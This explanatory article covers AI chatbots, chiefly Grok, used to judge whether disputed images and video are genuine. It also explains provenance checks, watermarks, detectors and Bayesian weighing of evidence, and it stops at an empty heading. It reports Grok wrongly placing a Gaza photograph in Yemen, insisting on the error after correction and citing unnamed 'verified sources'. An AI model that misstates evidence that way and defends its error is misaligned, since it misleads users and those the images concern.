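# AI chatbots as debunkers in disputes over whether images and video are genuine

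## What is disputed and who asks a chatbot to settle it

People who disagree about whether a photograph or video is genuine now often ask a chatbot, a program that answers in ordinary language. Many chatbots can also inspect images and search the web. The practice is most visible on X, formerly Twitter, where anyone can tag Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, under another person's post and ask whether the post is true. The answer appears in the thread for others to read. A chatbot used this way acts as a debunker, telling people that something they believe is false and why. It also has the less familiar job of confirming that a doubted picture is genuine.

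### The photograph of Mariam Dawwas

On 2 August 2025 Omar al-Qattaa, a photojournalist for the news agency AFP, photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Her mother told the agency that Mariam had weighed 25 kilograms before the war and now weighed nine. Aymeric Caron, a left-wing member of the French parliament, posted the picture the next day, and X users asked Grok where it came from. AFP's own account, *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025), reports that Grok identified the child as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old photographed in Yemen in October 2018. Grok also credited the picture to the New York Times photographer Tyler Hicks, according to *French MP slams Musk’s AI Grok for ‘spreading fake news’* (Brussels Signal, 2025).

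Users spread the answer widely, and some accused Caron of peddling disinformation. When people challenged Grok, it replied that it did not spread fake news and based its answers on "verified sources". Caron supplied evidence of the photograph's real origin, but Grok answered that its first response had been correct and that the later references concerned a different photo. It eventually admitted the error. When asked again the next day, it said once more that the photograph came from Yemen.

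AFP put the same photograph to Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral AI, and it also answered Yemen, although Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles. DW's *Fact check* (2025) showed that Grok had given the wrong location for two other genuine photographs from Gaza days earlier. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technological ethics whom AFP interviewed, offered a partial explanation for why Grok repeated its error after being corrected. Telling a model that its answer is wrong does not change its training data or its alignment (the later stage of training that shapes which answers it favours), so the next person to ask gets the same model. Diesbach thought a sensible reply would have been that the picture could come from Yemen, Gaza or almost any country with a famine.

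### What "is this real?" can mean

The dispute in that exchange was about the caption, not whether AI had made the picture. According to Grok's reply, the photograph was genuine but the caption gave the wrong child, country and year. A user who types "is this real?" may be asking any of four questions: whether AI generated the image, whether someone edited a genuine one, whether it shows a real scene that AI has sharpened or embellished, or whether the caption is true. Images that are genuine in one of these senses but not another are more common than one might expect.

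In 2025, pictures circulated that showed Egyptians sending bottles of food to Gaza by sea. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, concluded that AI had generated them; hands merged into bottles, and two of the images carried Grok's watermark. But legitimate news reports did show some Egyptians taking action, so what the pictures illustrated was not entirely invented.

People can also edit a genuine photograph to make it look fake. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital, then circulated it as proof that images of Palestinian victims are AI-made. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how the open-source investigator Tal Hagin traced the picture to its original, while the altered version kept circulating. A chatbot that examined only the altered version could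 correctly report AI manipulation but still mislead its reader about whether the man was really injured.

AI-enhanced images are harder to label as simply real or fake. During the 2026 war with Iran, people shared a sharp photograph of an American pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti local after parachuting from a jet. The pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand. AFP's fact-checkers, in a report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, found that the photograph contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind places in the pixels of images that participating AI tools make or edit. They also found a video of the same scene, satellite imagery that matched the location, and an earlier, blurry copy of the photograph without the added detail. The event appears to have happened, but AI had altered the photograph of it. Such alterations sometimes change what an image seems to show.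 After federal agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, someone enhanced a grainy frame from a genuine video, and some viewers of the result thought Pretti was holding a weapon when he had been holding a phone.

A miscaptioned image, which researchers also call out-of-context, is a genuine picture presented with a false place, date or subject. Other footage may have an accurate caption but still deceive through its framing. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians queuing and cheering at an aid site of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a body with US and Israeli backing. Social media users called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot regard the video as propaganda meant to suggest that Palestinians welcomed the foundation. They argue that the video's critics had good reason for distrust but made the wrong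 accusation. Telling those critics that the footage is real would be correct, but it would leave most of their complaint unanswered.

### Two errors, and who profits from each

A verdict on any of these questions can be wrong in two ways. Wrongful acceptance means saying or believing that a fake image is real or that a false caption is true. Wrongful rejection means saying or believing that a genuine image is fake, as in Grok's answer about Mariam Dawwas, which dismissed a genuine picture with a true caption. Grok has also made the first kind of error. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph from a White House dinner authentic.

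Making a chatbot more suspicious means it accepts fewer fakes but rejects more genuine pictures, and making it less suspicious has the opposite effect. A chatbot that called every disputed picture fake would never commit wrongful acceptance, but it would reject every genuine picture. To reduce both errors, it needs better discernment, the ability to tell true items from false ones. Signal detection theory treats this ability separately from a general readiness to believe or doubt.

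Unaided viewers are poor at telling real videos from AI-generated ones. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people equal numbers of each and asked them to judge every clip. Participants were right 60% of the time overall and 64% of the time on real footage. They wrongly rejected about 36% of the real clips and, by arithmetic, wrongly accepted about 44% of the synthetic ones. Sarfraz and colleagues describe a consistent bias toward assuming that clips are synthetic. That is hard to square with these averages, which imply that viewers chose "AI-generated" a little less than half the time, so it is safer to conclude that they were poor at recognizing both kinds of video.

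People can benefit from dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made, because everyone knows that fakes exist. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) named this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. For example, on 2 September 2025, reporters asked President Donald Trump about a video of a black bag falling from an upper window of the White House. Bennett (2025), TIME's senior White House correspondent, reports that Trump called it "probably AI-generated". Trump's press team had already indicated to reporters that the video was real, according to AM 920 The Answer's *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so*. Trump then said of future bad news, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

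*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling reports of scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw the politician's supposed reply. False claims of misinformation raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did. They worked mainly against written reports and largely failed against video, though in one study an appeal to partisan loyalty did discredit the footage. The claims did not consistently lower belief in the scandal itself, so some supporters may have wanted an excuse to back the politician more than an argument against the report. These results are several years old, and denials of video may have become more effective as synthetic video has improved.

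Doubt about whether a video is genuine can benefit people other than the person it shows. Early in Sudan's civil war, supporters of the army spread the story that Hmedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that all evidence of his survival was fake and AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) cites a survey in which 378 respondents had seen a later video of him; 47.4% of them distrusted it or were unsure. Other rumours claimed that Hmedti had a twin, so the figure cannot be attributed to AI alone. In court, a commander confronted with a video of an unlawful order may say that someone cloned the audio. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a study of the International Criminal Court, argues that such a claim can have procedural value even if it does not persuade the judges.

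People whose case rests on an image therefore lose if a chatbot wrongly rejects it as fake, but can live with the chatbot wrongly accepting it as genuine. People whom the image embarrasses have the reverse interest. The two sides can also switch roles, and Alimardani and Rigot write that the accusation of fakery "has no fixed political target". After US strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora labelled it AI-generated. Verification showed that it was authentic. The Iranian government, which had a long record of calling evidence against it fabricated, now needed people to believe a photograph.

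One error can also lead to the other. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of bloody streets in Tehran as a record of the killing of protesters that January. The killings were real, but fact-checkers showed that the image was fake. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this gave the Iranian state a way to cast suspicion on all the genuine documentation. A chatbot that tends toward either error therefore favors one side in practice, whatever its designers intended, and which side it favors will depend on the dispute.

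### How many people ask, and who reads the answer

Renault and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The best picture of what people doubt comes from *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which uses a 10% random sample of replies on X that tagged Grok in January and February 2026 and contained a phrase such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies nearly half a million over the two months.

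Wack and Warren excluded deleted posts and posts that were replies, then used another AI model, Claude, to sort Grok's answers by verdict. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Judging by Grok's verdicts, people who doubted a post enough to ask about it were about as likely to be doubting an accurate post as a false one. Claude classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Excluding those raised the share of "true" verdicts only to 53.2%.

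These verdicts are Grok's own, not ground truth. Wack and Warren checked them by having Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. On the claims it could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But two models can make the same mistake, as Grok and Le Chat did over Mariam Dawwas. The check is weaker still for images, because Perplexity received only the text of each post and a note that a picture or video accompanied it.

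About 5% of the requests that Grok answered in the sample, or some 1,500, were about whether an image or video was authentic. This category combines AI-made, doctored and miscaptioned material. The true number is probably higher, because the search phrases included "is this true" and "is this correct" but not "is this real" or "is this AI", which are natural ways to question a picture. The even split between true and false covers posts of every kind and may not hold for images.

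Someone who doubts a genuine picture has few other places to get it confirmed. Professional fact-checkers mostly publish on falsehoods; in a database of 39 organisations that Wack and Warren analysed, 8% of verdicts were "true". X's Community Notes lets volunteers write short notes on posts and rate one another's notes. A note appears publicly once raters who usually disagree find it helpful, but only if it marks the post as potentially misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and raters marked these "Helpful" more often than they did the critical notes (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). X displayed none of them, so a note confirming Caron's photograph would not have appeared publicly beneath the post.

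Grok, by contrast, answers almost everyone, with a median delay of 59 seconds in Wack and Warren's sample. But only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unspecified reports or searches, much as Grok had cited its "verified sources" in August 2025.

Few people see a typical answer. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies from March to May 2025, the first months in which users could call Grok into a thread. Requests to verify something made up 17.8% of the prompts. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, and 76.8% of users asked only once, although some of that may reflect the novelty of the feature. In 85.7% of cases where a post eventually received a visible Community Note, users had called on Grok before the note appeared. Occasionally an answer spreads beyond its thread, as the one about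 Yemen did, and people on one side of a dispute cite it as proof.

Diesbach advised against ever using chatbots to verify facts, but people do it anyway. This raises two questions. The first is whether, and under what conditions, a correction changes more minds when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. The second is how a chatbot can avoid both giving in to an objection that brings no evidence and claiming more certainty than the evidence allows, when the evidence on an image is incomplete and the user disputes the verdict.

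## What each kind of evidence shows about an image's origin

Provenance evidence is any information about where an image came from and how someone made or changed it, including signed metadata, watermarks, earlier copies, location and witness accounts. A careful checker starts with evidence from outside the image, because a false caption usually leaves no trace in the pixels. For example, when Grok wrongly said a photo of Mariam Dawwas was from Yemen, users could not have learned from a watermark check that she was in Gaza.

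### Earlier copies

A reverse image search takes a picture and returns web pages that contain the same picture or similar ones. A common method converts each picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists, and finds the closest lists in an index. If a copy is reliably dated before the supposed event, the caption is almost certainly false, since a photograph that was online in 2018 cannot show Gaza in 2025. An earlier copy can also expose an edit, as it did with the image of the three-legged man at Al Shifa Hospital.

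A reverse image search that finds no earlier copy proves little about an image's origin, because an image made an hour ago has no history online whether it is genuine or fake. An earlier copy may also exist in a private chat or on a site that the search engine has not indexed.

The most damaging failure is the false match, in which the search returns a similar picture and the checker takes it for the same one. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, report that similarity search is more prone to false matches than to misses, and that false matches increase as the database grows. They were discussing a database of images from Google's own models, but a search of the whole web should have the same weakness. Grok's answer about Mariam Dawwas was a false match, whatever process produced it, because it treated photographs of two different children as one. Checkers can guard against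 this error by comparing the two pictures side by side and looking for details that could not recur by chance, such as the folds of a sleeve.

### The photographer, the place and the time

An identified photographer can supply the original file, the frames before and after it, and an account of where and when the pictures were taken. An AFP photographer took the picture of Mariam Dawwas, so the evidence that its caption is accurate is about as strong as it can be.

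The original file often contains EXIF data, a record of the camera model, date and settings. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for its Gemini chatbot, recommends checking this data but notes that a screenshot can't be used for it. EXIF data carries no signature, so anyone can rewrite it. Publication by a news outlet is weaker evidence than a named photographer. Some outlets published the sharpened picture of the American pilot in Kuwait, according to AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026). In a war, the lack of a named photographer is weak evidence that an image is fake, because witnesses have good reasons to stay anonymous.

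Investigators check location by comparing buildings, roads and terrain with satellite imagery and other footage of the same place. They check time by looking at shadows, weather and dated reports. In the pilot's case, a video of the scene began circulating on 2 March 2026, and AFP pointed to reports from that day that Kuwait had mistakenly shot down three US warplanes.

A clear mismatch with the claimed location refutes the caption, but a match proves less, because someone can add things to a genuine photograph of the right place. For a test of AI detectors, the rating company NewsGuard used an AI tool to add smoke to a photograph so that a nuclear facility looked demolished. Such a picture would pass a location check. Some photographs, such as a close-up of a child in her mother's arms, show too little background for anyone to identify the location.

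### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are cryptographically signed metadata that records who made or edited a file and with what tool. They follow a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or program writes statements about the image, such as that a certain AI model created it, into a block called a manifest. It also computes a hash, a short number that changes if any byte of the image changes, and signs the statements and hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against the signer's public certificate and recompute the hash. If someone has altered the statements or the image without signing again, the check fails.

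Credentials can expose an artificial picture, as watermarks on AI output can, but they can also help show that a picture is genuine. Leica, Nikon and Sony have built C2PA into cameras, and Adobe has built it into Photoshop. The technology site Beebom (2026) described a demonstration in which Google's checker showed that a picture had been taken on a Pixel phone and later edited with generative AI.

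A valid credential proves who signed its statements and that nobody has changed them since, but it does not prove that they are true. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) centre their analysis on this distinction in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. A camera's signature also does not show whether the scene was staged.

Missing credentials prove almost nothing about an image's origin. Screenshots, uploads and format changes strip them, and most pictures never had any. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labels. An invalid credential can also have an innocent cause. Google lists several, including software that failed to update the record after an edit, an app outside the official list of conforming products, and a bug in the program that wrote the file.

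### Watermarks

A SynthID watermark is in the image's pixels, so it can survive a screenshot that destroys metadata. After an AI model produces an image, a neural network called the encoder changes the pixels very slightly in a pattern that depends on the image's content. A second network, the decoder, checks for the pattern. The pattern can also carry a short code that helps identify which customer or model produced the image. In the version for outside companies, this code is 136 bits long.

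The decoder returns a score, and someone must decide how high a score counts as a mark. Gowal and colleagues describe a method that compares the new image with stored examples. With *n* unmarked examples on file, it computes

p₀ = (1 + the number of unmarked examples that score at least as high as the new image) / (n + 1).

If there are 999 unmarked examples and none scores as high as the new image, p₀ is 1/1000. A system that reports a mark only when p₀ is 0.1% or less will raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of unmarked images, provided the stored examples resemble the images people submit. A second test counts how many marked examples score as low as the new image. If very few do, the image probably has no mark. If the two tests don't settle whether the image is marked, the system can abstain. Gemini's check can also return an unclear result, which Google attributes to very simple pictures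 and very small edits.

Gowal and colleagues tested the version of SynthID for outside companies on 10,000 photographs, using 30 common alterations such as cropping, rotation, compression and filters. With false alarms held to 0.1%, the decoder found 99.98% of the marks after alterations of random strength and 99.72% after the most severe ones. The detection rate for the next best watermark was 83.37% in the severe condition. These are the developer's own results and cover only one version. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no accuracy rates in the documents for Google's public checker. According to those documents, the checker can, very rarely, report a mark that is not there. Google counts a million verification requests a day, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on a million unmarked files would mean 1,000 files wrongly reported as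 marked.

A detected SynthID mark is highly reliable evidence that a participating tool made or edited the file. In July 2026, the mark was enough to expose a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, as a deepfake. The fact-checking site Snopes found the mark even though users had shared the picture on Reddit and X as screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The mark does not show how much of a picture AI changed. An attacker might also forge a mark on a genuine photograph to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues tried to reduce this threat by tying each mark's pattern to its image.

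Failing to find a mark shows very little about an image's origin. The image may have been made with a tool outside the marking scheme, or before the tool's maker joined, or later changes may have damaged the mark. The European Broadcasting Union saw SynthID's checker miss a Google AI image that had been photographed from a screen (EBU, 2026). Google tells users on its Gemini help page that a missing mark means Google's AI did not create or edit the image. This is an overstatement, because Google acknowledges further down the page that enough alterations can make a mark undetectable.

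Cropping an image can make its watermark undetectable, as a test of a rival watermark showed. In July 2026 Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, with an invisible mark called Content Seal. The company said that the mark would survive cropping, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*. Within days *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, a Reuters analysis by Vyas and Davis (2026), tested that claim. Meta's checker recognised all 40 of the original images. After the reporters cropped them to a half or a third of their size, it recognised only 45%, according to Clubic's *Meta a créé un outil pour détecter les images générées par IA* (2026). Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. People often crop pictures before reposting them, usually without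 meaning to hide anything.

### Which developers take part, and where people can check

The absence of a SynthID watermark is stronger evidence that an image isn't AI-generated when more developers use SynthID. Google launched it in 2023. Google's *SynthID Detector* reports that Nvidia became the first partner in 2025, marking video from its Cosmos model. According to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, OpenAI, Kakao (a South Korean internet company) and ElevenLabs (which makes synthetic voices) said in May 2026 that they would join.

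In early October 2026 Google opened a public SynthID portal that reads marks from four companies: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Apple will follow "soon", according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. xAI is not included, so the portal probably won't recognise a picture from Grok. Open-source models are also generally outside the scheme, and Anthropic was not taking part as of July. Meta has Content Seal, and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has a checker for its own tools. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI output in machine-readable form, but developers still use different marks, and the law does not help with pictures that already exist.

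OpenAI's tools illustrate the current state of checking. The company has attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 19 May, announced three further steps. OpenAI had become a conforming C2PA generator, which helps other platforms read and preserve its credentials. It began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its developer interface. It also opened a preview of a public page where anyone can upload an image and check it for either signal. On 31 July it let developers build the check into their own software and extended the watermark and the checker to audio, but the page does not accept video.

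If OpenAI's checker finds neither signal, it gives no definite conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made the image. OpenAI warns on its help page that even a detected signal does not confirm that the content is accurate, unedited or in its correct context, and does not identify who made it. A miscaptioned image can therefore have valid credentials.

Google added a SynthID check to the Gemini app on 20 November 2025, and in May 2026 it announced checks for both SynthID and Content Credentials in Search and Chrome. Android users can also check a picture with Circle to Search. In Gemini, users upload a file and ask whether AI made it. Kohli and Richardson (2025) write in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that the chatbot combines the watermark check with its "own reasoning" to answer. Users may not be able to tell the watermark result from a guess, and Gemini has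 at times contradicted itself about what the check found.

Google and OpenAI use the same watermark technology, but Gemini recognises only marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's page recognises only marks from OpenAI's. Gemini may therefore report finding no SynthID mark in a ChatGPT picture that contains one. People willing to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account can avoid this problem by using the portal, which *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents as covering partners' tools as well as Google's. The portal has daily limits, and its terms forbid bulk checks by software, so a company that runs a chatbot cannot simply send it every disputed picture.

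### AI detectors

An AI detector is a classifier that estimates from the pixels alone whether AI made an image. Developers train it on many genuine and artificial images until it picks up statistical differences between them. It gives a new image a score, usually presented as a probability, and a cut-off turns the score into a verdict. Nvidia's detector for newsrooms, for example, looks for traces in the statistics and frequency patterns of each video frame and combines what it finds into a score for the whole clip.

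Detectors can be tried on any picture because they need no cooperation from whoever made it. But they measure resemblance, so a positive result means that the picture resembles AI output by that classifier's measure, and a negative result means that the classifier found none of the traces it had learned. Gowal and colleagues, who build a competing technology, consider detectors generally less reliable than watermarks. They add that even a perfect detector would not usually reveal which tool an image came from.

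*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes NewsGuard's test of five well-known detectors in late April and early May 2026. The team took 15 authentic images related to the war with Iran from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth, and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make two altered versions of each. The light version improved the lighting and blurred parts of the background. The heavy version changed the meaning, for instance by showing a missile hitting a ship. The team ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated".

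| Detector | Authentic images called AI-generated | Lightly edited images called AI-generated | Heavily edited images called AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

Across all their verdicts, the five tools wrongly rejected authentic images 13.33% of the time and missed about a quarter of the heavily edited fakes. Hive's exact score on the edited fakes is unclear because NewsGuard reports it as both nine of 15 and 73.33%, which would be 11 of 15.

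Hive and Sightengine never rejected an authentic image, but they missed more of the heavily edited ones than the other tools did. This is the expected pattern if a tool simply has a higher threshold for calling an image fake. ScamAI had the most false alarms and still missed more fakes than both ZeroGPT and AI or Not, so it was worse than either at telling real images from fake ones in this test. The percentages are rough because there were only 15 images of each kind. A detector that wrongly rejects 18% of authentic images would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 15 of them.

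The detector makers mostly attributed the errors to the images. Dennis Ng, a co-founder of ScamAI, said that detectors generally need high resolution and that the company could tune its models to reduce false alarms. Rawad Baroud, the head of ZeroGPT, cited resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting, and conceded that news images from conflict zones often have several of these. Anatoly Kvitnitsky of AI or Not also cited low image quality. David Lissmyr, the founder of Sightengine, said that its basic model is designed to detect fully generated or heavily edited images and that its more advanced models detect lighter edits. Hive did not reply. If the makers are right about the cause, detectors will be less reliable for checking viral pictures, because the disputed images are often compressed, blurry pictures of violent events.

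Consulting several detectors is of limited help, because on 35 of the 45 images at least one tool's result differed from the others. Someone who wants a particular answer can keep trying tools until one gives it, and a single result can spread widely. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to show that he was alive, X users circulated a result from Hive that put the probability of AI generation at 96.9%, and some took it as proof that he was dead. Comparison with other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Blachez and colleagues suspect that the detector was wrong because a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background.

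### Visible flaws

Many people look for visible mistakes first, but these are better checked late. Google suggests looking for garbled text, malformed hands or teeth, inconsistent shadows and unnatural repeated patterns. An obvious error, such as the hands that merged into bottles in the pictures of Egyptians sending food to Gaza, is good evidence that AI generated at least that part of the image. Subtle errors are much weaker evidence, because motion blur, compression and awkward angles also produce odd shapes in genuine photographs.

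A picture without visible flaws may still be artificial, because image generators keep improving and people who make fakes can discard failed attempts. Unaided viewers are also poor judges, as Sarfraz and colleagues found with video. Flaws are most useful as a reason to look for better evidence. The four-fingered hands in the picture of the pilot were a correct sign that AI had been used, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the pilot did not exist.

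### A real event in an AI-enhanced picture

Two correct findings about that photograph appeared to conflict. One of Google's AI tools had processed the picture, yet the event had apparently happened. The earlier, blurry copy, which AFP found on the messaging service Telegram, reconciled them. AFP concluded that this copy may have been the starting point for the sharp version. AI checks had found the blurry copy to be real, but its earlier date is stronger evidence. Someone could also make a blurry copy by degrading the sharp one, and heavy degradation can erase a watermark.

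Enhancement can mislead. After Iranian strikes near Erbil airport in Iraq on 1 March 2026, people shared a picture of an enormous blaze, and it too carried a SynthID mark. The original showed the same scene with a far smaller fire, less smoke and duller colours. Evangelos Kanoulas, a professor of AI at the University of Amsterdam, told AFP that enhancement can make a crowd appear larger or a protest more violent. An AI tool that sharpens a face or an object has to invent detail the camera did not record, which is why the enhanced frame of Alex Pretti's shooting was such poor evidence of what he was holding.

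For images, SynthID's portal shows only whether a watermark is present, so it cannot distinguish the Erbil picture from a complete fabrication. A checker needs the original image or independent footage to find out what AI changed. With either, the checker can say that there was a fire near the airport and that the picture exaggerates its size, rather than calling the picture "AI-generated" or "real", both of which would mislead.

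### When credentials and watermark disagree

A file's metadata and its pixels can also contradict each other. A C2PA check examines the signed statements, a watermark check examines the pixels, and neither uses the other's result. Nemecek and colleagues showed that an AI-generated image can have a valid credential describing only human editing while its pixels contain a watermark indicating AI origin, with both passing their own checks. The public website for reading Content Credentials presented the image as a person's edited work and warned only that it did not recognise the signer.

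An image can carry both an AI watermark and a valid C2PA credential that doesn't mention AI, even if nobody forged a signature, because the C2PA standard does not oblige signers to disclose that AI generated an image. The watermark is positive evidence that AI was involved, so it outweighs the credential's omission. A checker who finds both should report the AI mark and treat the credential's account as incomplete.

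Checking the credential and the watermark together exposes the problem. A joint check by Nemecek and colleagues correctly classified all 3,500 of their test images, including compressed, cropped and simulated-screenshot versions. They used a single, robust watermark and controlled both the marking and the checking, so a perfect score is unlikely to carry over to pictures from the open web. If these changes had destroyed a weaker watermark, a joint check would have had nothing to compare the misleading credential with.

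## Turning mixed evidence into a verdict

Few disputed pictures come with a watermark or credential that settles the question. More often a checker has a detector's flag, a search that found nothing and a source with some reputation, and must decide how much each should count. Bayes' rule offers a consistent way to do so. Take the odds that the picture is fake before a piece of evidence arrives, and multiply them by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the picture is fake than if it is genuine:

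odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds that the material is fake, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, as *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) points out for DNA profiles. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) sets out a framework in which the starting odds are a personal judgement, so two people can accept the same ratio and still reach different conclusions.

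### From a detector's flag to a probability

Suppose a user asks about a photograph of a burning ship, and an AI detector flags it as fake. Suppose also that the detector flags 80% of fakes and 13.33% of genuine pictures. The second figure is the rate at which the five tools in NewsGuard's test wrongly rejected authentic images. The likelihood ratio is then 80/13.33, or 6. If an anonymous account posted the photograph and the checker has no reason to lean either way, the odds start at 1 to 1. The flag raises them to 6 to 1, an 86% probability that the picture is fake. Even odds are a rough but defensible starting point for a picture that someone already doubts, since Grok rated about half of the doubted posts in Wack and Warren's sample true.

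If the photograph instead comes from a known news agency, the checker might put the chance of fakery at 10% (also assumed). The odds then start at 1 to 9, and the same flag raises them to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. Of 1,000 such photographs, 100 would be fake, and the detector would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 120 of the 900 genuine ones, so only 80 of its 200 flags would be right.

If the detector wrongly flags 40% of genuine pictures, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability that the agency's photograph is fake is only 18%. ScamAI performed roughly this way in the test by Blachez and colleagues.

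People who quote a detector's score as proof skip this calculation. Hive gave the video of Netanyahu in a café a score of 96.9%. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) explains that a score between 0 and 1 is not a likelihood ratio. To get a ratio from a score, someone must first calibrate it against examples of known origin. Even if Hive's score had been perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of real and fake clips, the ratio would have been about 31, and a viewer who began at 10% should have ended at 78%.

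### A missing watermark

Suppose next that a checker looks for a watermark on the ship photograph and finds none. Assume that half of all fakes carry a detectable mark and that no genuine picture does. The checker would then find no mark on 50% of fakes and 100% of genuine pictures, so the ratio is 1/2. Even odds that the photograph is fake become 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. The photograph is now more likely to be genuine, but that chance of fakery is far too high for a verdict of "real".

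A missing watermark is weak evidence that an image is genuine when few fakes carry one. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, checked 200 pictures that X users had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 in the week after its release in April 2026. OpenAI was only beginning to add SynthID watermarks, and its checker found them in 36 of these pictures and in none of 200 genuine photographs. At that rate, if an image had a 50% chance of being fake before the check, finding no watermark would lower that chance only to 45%.

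Finding a mark is much stronger evidence. If half of fakes carry one and the decoder raises a false alarm on 0.1% of genuine pictures, the likelihood ratio is 500, which raises the probability that the agency's photograph is fake from 10% to 98%.

A checker who has both a detector's flag and a missing mark can multiply the two ratios, 6 × 1/2 = 3, which gives the agency's photograph a 25% chance of being fake. This works only if the two results are independent given whether the picture is fake, which means the detector must catch unmarked fakes as often as marked ones. This is roughly true because the detector and the watermark decoder respond to different features, but heavy compression can weaken both.

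### Likelihood ratios for pictures that people share

The assumed detection rate of 80% is generous. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Each fake had evidence of its origin, such as a fact-check or the creator's admission. No system caught 80% of the fakes. The last three columns of the table below follow from the first two by Bayes' rule.

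| System | Fakes flagged | Genuine pictures flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance of a fake after a flag, from even odds | Chance of a fake after "real", from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 | 97% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 24 | 96% | 38% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 18 | 95% | 31% |
| Average of ten specialised visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 2.4 | 70% | 45% |
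| FakeVLM, a language model trained for forensics | 66.5% | 49.5% | 1.3 | 57% | 40% |

The first three systems are general-purpose models of the kind that run chatbots. Their "fake" verdicts are strong evidence, but their "real" verdicts are weak evidence because they miss 40% or more of the fakes. A chatbot that gives both verdicts with equal confidence therefore misleads people mainly when it labels a picture real.

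This weakness doesn't show up in results from standard test collections. One detector that Yu and colleagues trained, PE-518, averaged 95% accuracy across eight older collections. If an image had an even chance of being fake, a verdict of "real" from PE-518 would lower that chance to 7% on those collections, but only to 44% on the circulating pictures. Small edits are especially hard to detect. In 17 of 20 pairs of an original photograph and its AI edit, most systems accepted both as real. None could tell a photograph of a shopfront from a version in which someone had removed two parked vehicles to make it look as if a fire hazard had been cleared.

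### When detectors agree

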